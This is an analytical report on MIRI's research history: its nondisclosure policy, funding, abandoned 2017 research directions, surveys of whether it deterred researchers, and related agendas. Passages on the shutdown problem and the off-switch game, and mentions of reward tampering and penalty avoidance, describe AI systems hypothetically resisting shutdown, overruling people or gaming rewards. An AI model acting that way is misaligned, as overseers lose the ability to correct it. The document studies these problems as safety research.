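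MIRI's secrecy may have reduced donations. According to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the year-end campaign raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or could no longer judge its research. MIRI could not say how much this mattered, and it listed seven other possible causes, including changes in US tax law and lower cryptocurrency prices than in 2017. The largest drop came between 2017 and 2018, when MIRI had only just announced the policy, so secrecy can't explain most of the decline.

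People who hoped to work on alignment also objected. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared MIRI's announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. One commenter pointed out that someone who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading what it was publishing now, and suggested releasing rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would not need a formal paper. A doctoral student whose dissertation dealt with similar problems understood the reasons for the policy but feared spending years rediscovering something MIRI already knew about a new kind of optimization.

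MIRI could still recruit. It added eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, and a ninth was due to bring the team to 20. It usually found recruits through four-and-a-half-day residential workshops for computer scientists, and it ran eight of these in 2019. But machine-learning researchers earn credit for papers that others can test and cite, and the undisclosed projects produced none. Anyone who left MIRI after several years on these projects would have had little to show another employer.

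### Reactions on forums and in machine learning

Most of the recorded reaction came from people who already followed alignment research. Ben Pace, the most active commenter on Bensinger's post, found the policy sensible for a group that cared only about making progress. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who credited his success to an ability to work alone. But Pace thought closed research was a very bad strategy for outreach and building a field. David Manheim saw a parallel in biosecurity, where researchers avoid discussing some dangers in public because doing so could give bad actors ideas. In his experience, having to keep what one thinks separate from what one says is a real burden.

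Other commenters tried to help with the research, even though they knew only its themes. John Maxwell thought MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" in two senses. In machine learning the word almost always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted the two had much in common. Another commenter questioned the search for an alternative to neural networks. Any program that recognizes cats will be very complicated, the commenter argued, so a different type of model won't remove the complexity, though it might divide it into pieces small enough for people to understand. By publishing its technical work, MIRI could have received more comments like these, which bear on whether its main aim was achievable.

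Academic machine-learning researchers left almost no public record of a reaction to MIRI's nondisclosure policy or to the research done under it. They had no paper to review, cite or refute, so their silence isn't evidence about the quality of the work. It also isn't good evidence that secrecy harmed MIRI's reputation among them, since most had paid little attention to its public papers, though the policy did make it harder for MIRI to gain their attention.

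### The grants of 2019 and 2020

MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, continued to support it despite the secrecy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added in November 2019, on top of the three-year grant of 2017. Open Philanthropy reported another grant, of $7,703,750, in February 2020. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, provided $6,243,750 of this, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020). Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided the remaining $1,460,000. During 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, which covered more than half of its spending that year.

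When it made these larger grants, Open Philanthropy wrote both times that it saw the main arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before. It now set the amounts by combining the judgments of a committee that advised it on grants related to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It did not mention any new technical review like those of 2016 and 2017. The grants show that a well-informed funder was willing to pay for research that it had doubts about and that MIRI mostly did not publish, but they provide no new evidence of what machine-learning researchers thought.

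### What "largely failed" meant

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. As an abstract example, he said the team might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and arranging things, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which would simplify its theories. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, but he expected exciting results "reasonably soon".

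A year later, in MIRI's strategy update of December 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was unsure whether to blame the way MIRI had carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He did not report that anyone had proved the central idea wrong or that a system had failed a decisive test.

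Part of the reason was speed. Soares thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was not worth continuing even if it might eventually succeed. Someone who expected advanced AI to take longer could have continued with the same results. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff tried to rescue the projects, while others moved to different experiments or left.

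Because MIRI had published so little, other researchers could learn almost nothing from the failure. With a detailed account, they could have avoided the same approach or looked for a mistake that MIRI had missed. The student who had feared rediscovering MIRI's insights could now unknowingly repeat its failure.

MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of other alignment researchers' proposals and did not expect MIRI's next projects to resemble the research that was popular elsewhere, so the announcement was not a concession to the views of MIRI's critics.

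MIRI continued to work on agent foundations after the announcement, in which it named two theories as its most interesting public work of the year. Both dealt with problems from embedded agency. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as dependent on how one chooses to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for an agent whose hypotheses may all be false, the difficulty that had worried Shah. MIRI warned that such public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

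Some readers still misunderstood the announcement. One wrote on a forum that MIRI was giving up its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back the research begun in 2017, not its agent foundations projects. The reader explained that they had used "agent foundations" to mean any research into the basis of agency. MIRI had encouraged this broad reading in 2018, when Soares described the new research as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles.

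### Later statements by MIRI and its staff

The leaders soon became pessimistic about more than the 2017 directions. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022 he posted a mock strategy update about dying with dignity. Both statements were about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI rather than the merits of a particular research program.

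A MIRI employee gave a more specific account in 2022. The employee said that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no direction promising enough to become MIRI's main focus. The research had produced results, the employee explained, but too slowly for the two men to think it would help humanity survive. This judgment seems to include agent foundations, because the employee was talking about all of MIRI's major research programs. However, the employee had not checked the wording with either man.

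MIRI also kept funding agent foundations. The same employee distinguished ideas with a "tiny scrap" of hope, which MIRI would fund, from ideas with enough hope for the whole institute to concentrate on. MIRI had none of the second kind, but it thought several projects were still worth supporting. Bourgon later confirmed that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave smaller-scale support to both agent foundations and what remained of the 2017 directions.

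At the start of 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its first priority. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it did so because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The first reason applies to all alignment research, including that of MIRI's critics, rather than specifically to agent foundations. MIRI was still supporting several technical programs. One person at MIRI disagreed with the change and argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the long run, partly because its experience with agent foundations could help others develop theories for safety standards.

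In June 2024, MIRI made its first announcement directly about agent foundations, reporting that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had set up the team and acted as its sponsors, had become increasingly doubtful as AI advanced that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it operate as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funds, but decided against both. It praised the team for "some stellar work". MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called the program "recently discontinued".

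In the discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI development would not support research during the pause. Bensinger replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope overall in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed. He said MIRI still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more. His reply doesn't fully answer the question, because the leaders had said they ended the program for lack of time, and the pause MIRI was now asking for would provide that time.

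Some supporters of the research thought it might do better away from MIRI. One had drafted an open letter against the decision but, after talking with the team, concluded it would be healthier for these researchers to raise their own money and set their own agenda than to stay in an organization with little hope for their work. Others expected that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now be more willing to pay for the mathematics. A new network applied for funding on behalf of several former staff but received relatively little. Demski continued to study when one intelligent system can trust another, asked readers to support him directly, and hoped to make his research more open.

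MIRI made no comparable announcement about agent foundations in 2025. In its appeal for donations that December, it said it still supported a small amount of alignment research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, the employee who called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk", also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He may have meant the last phase of the 2017 directions or a later project, but not agent foundations, which he listed separately as a success.

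The secrecy policy was still affecting MIRI's reputation among donors at the time of the same discussion. A prospective donor, believing that MIRI had deliberately withheld most of its work, asked for a list of its recent projects and their costs. Sabien thought that people exaggerated the role of secrecy. He said MIRI had no such list mainly because it wanted to be free to try unusual things without justifying each one, and he accepted that this would put some donors off.

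### How several statements became one verdict

People who followed MIRI from a distance tended to combine these statements into a single story, that MIRI had tried agent foundations and admitted defeat. One reason is that they had seen only part of its work. The published papers were mostly about logic and decision theory, as one forum participant reminded a MIRI employee who was trying to correct this impression. When MIRI announced that its research had failed, readers thought of the research they knew. The failure of its private work therefore damaged the reputation of its public work, a drawback of nondisclosure that MIRI had not listed.

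The merged verdict also affected how people judged other researchers. Someone whose work MIRI had once funded recalled that when MIRI seemed to declare defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. Another forum participant argued that because MIRI had money in the bank and long experience, its refusal to keep funding such research should count against other neglected approaches to alignment as well. A third accepted the MIRI leaders' opinion of the work they had paid for but thought it was wrong to apply that opinion to everyone else's work, and was optimistic about several newer mathematical approaches, including singular learning theory, which studies how neural networks learn.

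The third participant was right to limit the inference. The June 2024 statement shows that MIRI's leaders no longer expected agent foundations to succeed in time, and anyone who had relied on their earlier confidence should take this into account. But they changed their minds largely because of how soon they expected advanced AI, so people who expect it later have less reason to doubt the research. The change is also weak evidence for anyone who never trusted the leaders' judgment, so a critic who dismissed MIRI's optimism in 2016 can't consistently treat its later pessimism as proof that the mathematics was worthless.

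The distinction had mostly disappeared by 2026. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened*, one reader defended "MIRI's attempt to solve technical alignment" as if it had been a single effort, and another had the impression that not much had come out of agent foundations. The second reader may be right, but the evidence would have to come from published agent foundations results.

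## Testimony and surveys on whether MIRI put researchers off alignment

Open Philanthropy made the most direct claim that MIRI harmed alignment research, in announcing its 2016 grant to MIRI. It wrote that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and that it believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to do technical work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas. It also said that unprofessional behavior by some of MIRI's staff had created similar risks, and that it saw potential for more such harm.

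Open Philanthropy listed the complaint that MIRI put researchers off alignment separately from its doubts about MIRI's mathematics, so it was blaming MIRI's manner and conduct. But it said that researchers feared association with both MIRI and its ideas, so some may also have been avoiding MIRI's claims about catastrophe.

Open Philanthropy did not name any researcher who had stayed away or describe any incident. That is understandable, because naming people who feared being linked to MIRI would have linked them to it publicly. Such people are also unlikely to come forward. Open Philanthropy's staff talked to AI researchers about grants, so they were well placed to hear private complaints, and MIRI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication. But readers can't tell how many researchers Open Philanthropy had in mind, or whether it had heard from them directly.

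In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with inspiring other researchers and giving substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer program for mathematically talented students. It did not estimate whether MIRI had attracted more people to alignment than it had put off.

### What three early critics told MIRI

Karnofsky had been unhappy with MIRI's strategy well before the grant. In October 2013, when he was co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he, Steinhardt and Amodei met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Both later advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an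 edited transcript of the meeting. All three critics already cared about AI safety, and they objected to both MIRI's manner and its research.

Yudkowsky complained that people proposing ways to make AI safe hardly ever asked how their proposals could fail. Karnofsky thought this was because few of them took the problem seriously yet, and that self-criticism was routine in established fields. Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that he seemed to judge people's ability by whether they agreed with things he considered obvious, and advised MIRI not to judge newcomers by their specific proposals for at least the first 100 hours. One of the proposals Yudkowsky had in mind was Karnofsky's. Karnofsky said he had presented it only as a possibility that MIRI should discuss, but Yudkowsky found such disclaimers "fundamentally unconvincing". A researcher less interested in the subject could easily have given up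 at this point.

Some of the trouble was misunderstanding. One of MIRI's best-known research problems was the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor that uses the same formal logic. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt several times that this was not a big obstacle to building AI, and that he valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt took him to mean that it was a small obstacle MIRI expected to overcome, but Yudkowsky thought real AI systems might never run into it. Steinhardt admitted that he had only skimmed MIRI's paper on it. But he was a sympathetic computer scientist who had talked to Yudkowsky repeatedly, so others probably misread the purpose of the research too.

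Yudkowsky and Steinhardt made more progress on the problem of a shutdown button. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an agent that has a goal, such as stacking blocks as high as possible, and can rewrite itself, but does not try to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt first suggested a program that checks for a signal every thousand steps and halts when it gets one. Yudkowsky objected that the check was part of the machine and not of the agent's goals, so the agent would build itself a new machine without it as soon as it could. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said that he understood the problem and could explain why it was important. By then the two men understood each other, but Steinhardt still thought this was the wrong problem to work on because others had to come first.

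MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed several of his views poorly and supplied his own versions. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description of a problem was enough to interest academics, who are trained to make problems precise once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to do at least half the work before handing a problem to anyone else. Karnofsky and Amodei also considered it relatively easy to win support for safety, while Yudkowsky considered it hard. The summary does not mention researchers who were afraid of being associated with MIRI.

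In January 2014, Steinhardt and Muehlhauser discussed why researchers were hard to reach, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Muehlhauser thought it was because they had so many unfamiliar arguments to absorb. Steinhardt thought cultural distance and poor communication might be bigger problems. He said that much of Yudkowsky's writing was not clear or concise, and that it was better at "evangelizing for a particular view" than at winning over skeptical readers. One of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was a claim he disagreed with, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. He thought MIRI could argue for safety research without it, by pointing out that people were increasingly relying on autonomous systems and that poorly engineered systems have bad outcomes.

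But Steinhardt also said that some academics who did engage with MIRI thought decision theory looked irrelevant. He agreed with them, so he could not tell MIRI how to change their minds. Others might have thought the problem was important but not yet ready to be solved. Politer or clearer writing would not have changed either opinion. Muehlhauser added that many AI researchers had never thought about the issue. Some would tell him that AI was 300 years away, then admit that they had read nothing on the question. MIRI can hardly have caused that indifference, although it had not overcome it.

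Steinhardt disliked Yudkowsky's writing, rejected some of MIRI's claims and saw no use for its decision theory, yet he told Muehlhauser that he thought AI safety was a really important problem. In 2016 he and Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Both are good witnesses to what irritated researchers about MIRI, but their careers show that irritation did not always drive people away. Because they were already interested in AI safety when they met MIRI's staff, their cases can't show how MIRI affected researchers who were not yet interested.

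### What surveys of AI researchers asked

The main surveys of AI researchers have asked about AI risk, not about MIRI. In the newest, by Field, 111 respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew eight concepts. Of these respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

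A third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. More than three-quarters had at most heard of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Respondents less familiar with such concepts were also less concerned. People can't be put off by ideas they have never encountered, so unfamiliarity probably explains more of the field's indifference than dislike does. But some people may be unfamiliar with the ideas because they think the risk is imaginary, or dislike those who warn about it, and so have little reason to read about it.

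The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a definition Field took from Bensinger at MIRI. But none of the survey's statements or concepts concerned opinions of MIRI. Testing Open Philanthropy's claim would require asking researchers whether they had heard of MIRI, whether they had considered working on alignment, and why they did or didn't pursue it. A small survey might still miss the effect. If one researcher in 20 had avoided alignment because of MIRI, a sample of 111 would include only five or six such people, and they would be among the least likely to answer an email about AI risk.

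AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed thousands of researchers who published at NeurIPS. According to Field, roughly 40% of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. This shows that concern about catastrophe is common among researchers, but not what caused it. They may have been persuaded by MIRI, reached the same view despite disliking MIRI, or never heard of it.

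Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In the discussion of *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most of the interviewees had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead.

Gates asked interviewees what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five accepted it at some point in the interview, including 30 who had not heard of alignment. Those who had heard of alignment were slightly more likely to accept the argument. They would probably have been less likely to accept it if MIRI had badly damaged the subject's reputation. But this is weak evidence against such damage, because people who find an idea plausible are more likely to read about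 it and remember its name.

Gates also asked some researchers whether they would consider working on alignment. Thirteen of the 55 who answered were potentially interested, though almost all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The rest usually said they had other priorities and skills, or would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Dislike of MIRI was not a common reason. However, Gates was less likely to ask researchers who had rejected the arguments, who were the people MIRI was most likely to have put off. Some interviewees may also have found it more polite to mention other priorities than to criticize a group the interviewer might admire.

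In a smaller study, Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred readings aimed at their own field, which were usually more technical, less philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. This fits Steinhardt's advice to MIRI eight years earlier. It suggests that researchers would have liked a different style of writing better, but not that MIRI's style had turned anyone against the subject.

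The earliest interviews date from 2011 and 2012, before MIRI made technical research its main work. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* summarizes answers Alexander Kruel got from 37 experts in areas related to AI. Most seem to have found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction. Pat Hayes put the probability at zero and called the idea ludicrous, while Peter Gacs put it near 1%. Among the 20 who gave full estimates, the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, so the experts weren't all assuming that such AI was centuries away.

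Kruel asked experts for the chance of human extinction if someone built a self-modifying AI that had not been proved safe. Those who answered "zero" were therefore rejecting MIRI's central warning even for an AI built without the precautions MIRI wanted. They can't have been reacting to the agent foundations agenda, which MIRI did not publish until 2014.

Kruel wrote to well-known researchers and to people others had suggested, so the interviewees are not a random sample. *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces the email, which told recipients that the interview was for LessWrong. None of the six standard questions was about MIRI, but two interviewees made relevant remarks. Gacs thought the questions and the LessWrong website seemed influenced by the books of Ray Kurzweil, a popular futurist. Eray Ozkural thought MIRI was serving a useful purpose by highlighting ethics in AI research,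 although he did not think its main worry, "friendly" AI, was a big concern.

### Four possible causes of dislike

A researcher who dislikes MIRI may object to its research, its claims about catastrophe, its manner or the community around it. Someone who thinks agent foundations is useless can still work on another approach to alignment. Someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible has much less reason to work on preventing it. Someone who dislikes only MIRI's manner or community might agree about the danger and still avoid a subject that colleagues associate with MIRI.

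All four objections also appear in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. McLean invited several people from MIRI, but none was available, so MIRI had little chance to answer its critics. All the interviewees took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews left out anyone who had left the field or never entered it because of MIRI.

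Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Four thought the field's research had the same problem, and two criticized MIRI for relying on idealized agents such as AIXI. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had led the Cambridge session on *Logical Induction* in 2018, thought that past projects based only on theory had not worked well and expected the same of current ones. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's choice. He thought theory was the best that researchers could do when MIRI did much of this work, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he said experiments had since become the better option. All of these people were still working on AI safety or closely involved with it, so their low opinion of the theory had not turned them against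 the subject.

Objections to the claims about catastrophe are harder to separate from opinions of alignment as a whole. Four of McLean's interviewees thought that some people in AI safety pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and one complaint was that Yudkowsky was too confident that things would go wrong. David Krueger, by contrast, thought the field was too afraid of language such as "AI might take over", which gets people's attention. Even a moderate tone would probably not have won over Hayes, who rejected the possibility itself. But starting from the failures of ordinary software, as Steinhardt advised, might interest researchers who doubt that AI could cause extinction.

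These interviews predate Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title states the claim about catastrophe far more prominently than any of MIRI's mathematical papers do, so researchers who first encounter MIRI through the book may form an opinion of MIRI without knowing that agent foundations exists.

MIRI could have changed how it communicated without giving up its beliefs or its research. Six of McLean's interviewees thought people in AI safety could communicate better with the wider world. Two blamed the jargon of the online rationalist community, such as "x-risk" for existential risk and "p(doom)" for the probability of disaster, which can put off outsiders and make newcomers feel they are joining a cult. These complaints resemble Open Philanthropy's from 2016, but they concern a much larger group than MIRI's staff.

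Eight interviewees thought the AI safety community was too insular. Two wanted more contact with universities, because many researchers in the field published only on online forums, where work usually received less peer review. Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, including MIRI, had been too secretive. She took secrecy as a sign that results were not very good, partly because researchers with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. Holly Elmore suspected the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things the same way.

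Four interviewees also thought that too many people in AI safety adopted the opinions of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Alex Turner called this "hero worship". An academic might reasonably hesitate to join a field with that reputation, even if MIRI's staff were courteous and its theorems correct. MIRI spent years building this community and shares responsibility for it, but not for everything its members say. Researchers who keep their distance may not know or care which of the field's habits began at MIRI, so they could sincerely blame MIRI for what others did.

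## How other alignment agendas fared

If researchers feared being associated with MIRI, as Open Philanthropy stated, the alignment agendas most like MIRI's in their people, vocabulary or methods should have had the most trouble attracting researchers. Their authors should also have had the most reason to hide the resemblance. This can be checked against four agendas from the same period, which differ widely in how close they were to MIRI.

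### Value alignment and corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people who run it. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, introduced the term in a paper for a 2015 workshop of AAAI, a major AI conference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Any agents it builds should behave the same way, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. The MIRI paper showed how hard it is to write down a goal that meets all these requirements.

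Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed both this problem and the broader alignment problem, which it called value alignment. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and his group published at the field's main conferences. The NeurIPS paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined value alignment as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's preferences, which only the person knows.

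In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 points and a staple at 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is doing so learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it started with no idea of her preferences, it now guesses on average that a paperclip is worth 0.75, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 points to her. She does better to make one of each. She loses 0.04 points on her own two items, but a robot that expects her to teach it can infer that she likes the two kinds about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Earlier methods, in which a robot watches an expert at work, don't allow for this sort of teaching.

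The group then turned to MIRI's shutdown problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth minus 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If she knows which case is real, she will switch the robot off when the plan is bad, so waiting for her is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

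This reason depends on the robot being unsure what she wants and on her choosing well. With these numbers, the robot does better to ignore her if she picks wrongly more than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain of her preferences gains nothing by waiting, and should overrule her if it thinks she might make a mistake. Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's articles on alignment, has an article on the closely related objection that a robot will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what people want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later version of the model, cites that article.

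The Berkeley researchers openly acknowledged the connection to MIRI. They called their model "similar in spirit" to MIRI's shutdown problem, and reported that MIRI's approach could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. They also traced value alignment to a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, which gave the subject a respectable origin. If they had been anxious about MIRI's reputation, they could have cited Wiener and left MIRI out.

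MIRI also gave this research some direct help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) "grew out of a MIRIx workshop", according to its acknowledgments. Through the MIRIx program, MIRI supported workshops that other people organized. The paper works out what the robot should do for any beliefs it might hold and any pattern of human error, whereas the Berkeley group had assumed particular statistical patterns. The Australian Research Council, an ordinary science funder, also paid for part of the work.

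Value alignment became a normal academic topic. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that it has received considerable attention in research on how people and robots work together. Progress on the original formulation was slower. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable but described real-world value alignment as still far off.

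Researchers who work on corrigibility have kept MIRI's word for it, although "interruptible" or "shutdownable" would have served for much of their work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) begins with a paraphrase of MIRI's definition, then proves that an agent can satisfy it in a version of the off-switch game with incomplete information. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who published a paper on the shutdown problem in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, has proposed agents that compare only futures of equal length, so that they have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer one by avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the shutdown button with any request to shut down, but it still starts from MIRI's 2015 paper.

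However, few people study corrigibility full time. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the subject into two lines of work and estimates that each has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The estimates are rough because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

MIRI's own move from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" was the clearest change of terminology in this area. Together with its 2013 name change, this suggests that MIRI thought names could put people off, but it doesn't show how many people were put off.

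### The framing of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented AI safety as the prevention of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers wrote the preprint with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google Brain. They used an office-cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess. It should learn which objects people want to keep without asking about every one, and try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It should also notice when it has moved from an office to a factory, where its habits may be dangerous.

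"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems and, for each, suggested experiments that researchers could run immediately. This probably contributed a lot to the paper's success, since it gave graduate students something to test and publish.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", referring to superintelligent systems with badly specified goals. They thought invoking such scenarios could make discussion speculative and imprecise, and cited critics who had complained of this. Their survey of related work listed MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described its research as "at a more philosophical level", in contrast to their own focus on experiments and modern machine learning.

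This paper is the clearest evidence from these agendas that alignment researchers were distancing their work from MIRI's. Two years earlier, Steinhardt had advised MIRI to start from the failures of poorly engineered systems, because he thought academics would accept that more easily. He and his co-authors now did much the same, so it is reasonable to think they chose their examples partly with skeptical colleagues in mind. But they gave precision as their reason and never mentioned embarrassment. They also had an obvious scientific reason for the contrast, since they worked on machine learning and MIRI mostly did not.

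Amodei and colleagues also gave MIRI credit, citing several of its papers and noting that it had studied some of the same problems, such as an agent tampering with its own reward. Open Philanthropy reported that its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI should get some money in recognition of its early work on value alignment. The advisers seem to have wanted a different approach from MIRI's without rejecting MIRI altogether.

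*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had readers well beyond the groups that already followed MIRI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it as background for its chapter on safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a commonly cited taxonomy but, after comparing three of its problems with real cases, argues that such frameworks overlook important aspects of those cases.

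The paper's success shows that MIRI had not made safety unacceptable to machine-learning researchers by 2016. But if they accepted the paper partly because it was distanced from MIRI, its success would support Open Philanthropy's claim.

### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in a 2017 paper to teach systems to play video games and control simulated robots. Companies later applied it to language models, with people comparing answers to the same question.

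Christiano and Leike, who had both written about reflective oracles with MIRI researchers, wrote that paper with Amodei and others. Despite these ties to MIRI, the agenda used ordinary machine-learning methods and did not need MIRI's vocabulary. It was also the most widely adopted of the four. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to do alignment research with an emphasis on theory, calls it today's primary alignment technique. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time equivalents work on aligning models by adjusting their outputs, mostly in the training teams of AI companies.

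Christiano and Leike both worked with MIRI and still led research that the whole industry adopted. Arb Research names Leike as head of one safety team at Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI, as head of another. These careers count against the idea that contact with MIRI carried a lasting stigma. However, all three, like Steinhardt and Amodei, had already chosen to work on alignment, and all three moved toward experiments on machine-learning systems.

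The wide use of human feedback is also weak evidence about MIRI's reputation. The technique made products better, so a company that wants a helpful chatbot has a reason to use it whatever the company thinks of alignment researchers.

Wide use also doesn't show that the method solves the problem MIRI was worried about. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He worries that a system trained with penalties for bad behavior may learn to avoid the penalties rather than the behavior. He thinks researchers should prepare a more theoretical approach in case this happens.

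### Theory close to MIRI's own

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is one of the closest to MIRI's program, and a draft of hers was part of the 2016 review. The agenda includes infra-Bayesianism and aims for a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. Kosoy wants to use this theory to derive the conditions a training method would have to meet. Arb Research counts only three full-time researchers on the agenda but lists four funders, including Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies.

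Some recent papers from Kosoy's agenda have titles in terms familiar to machine-learning theorists, such as "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making". MIRI's 2016 paper on delayed feedback had rejected regret as a measure of success, and Kosoy's use of it makes the research easier for the field to judge. Kosoy may have chosen it for that reason, but regret bounds are also a natural goal for a theory of learning, and the agenda's connection to MIRI is still easy to find.

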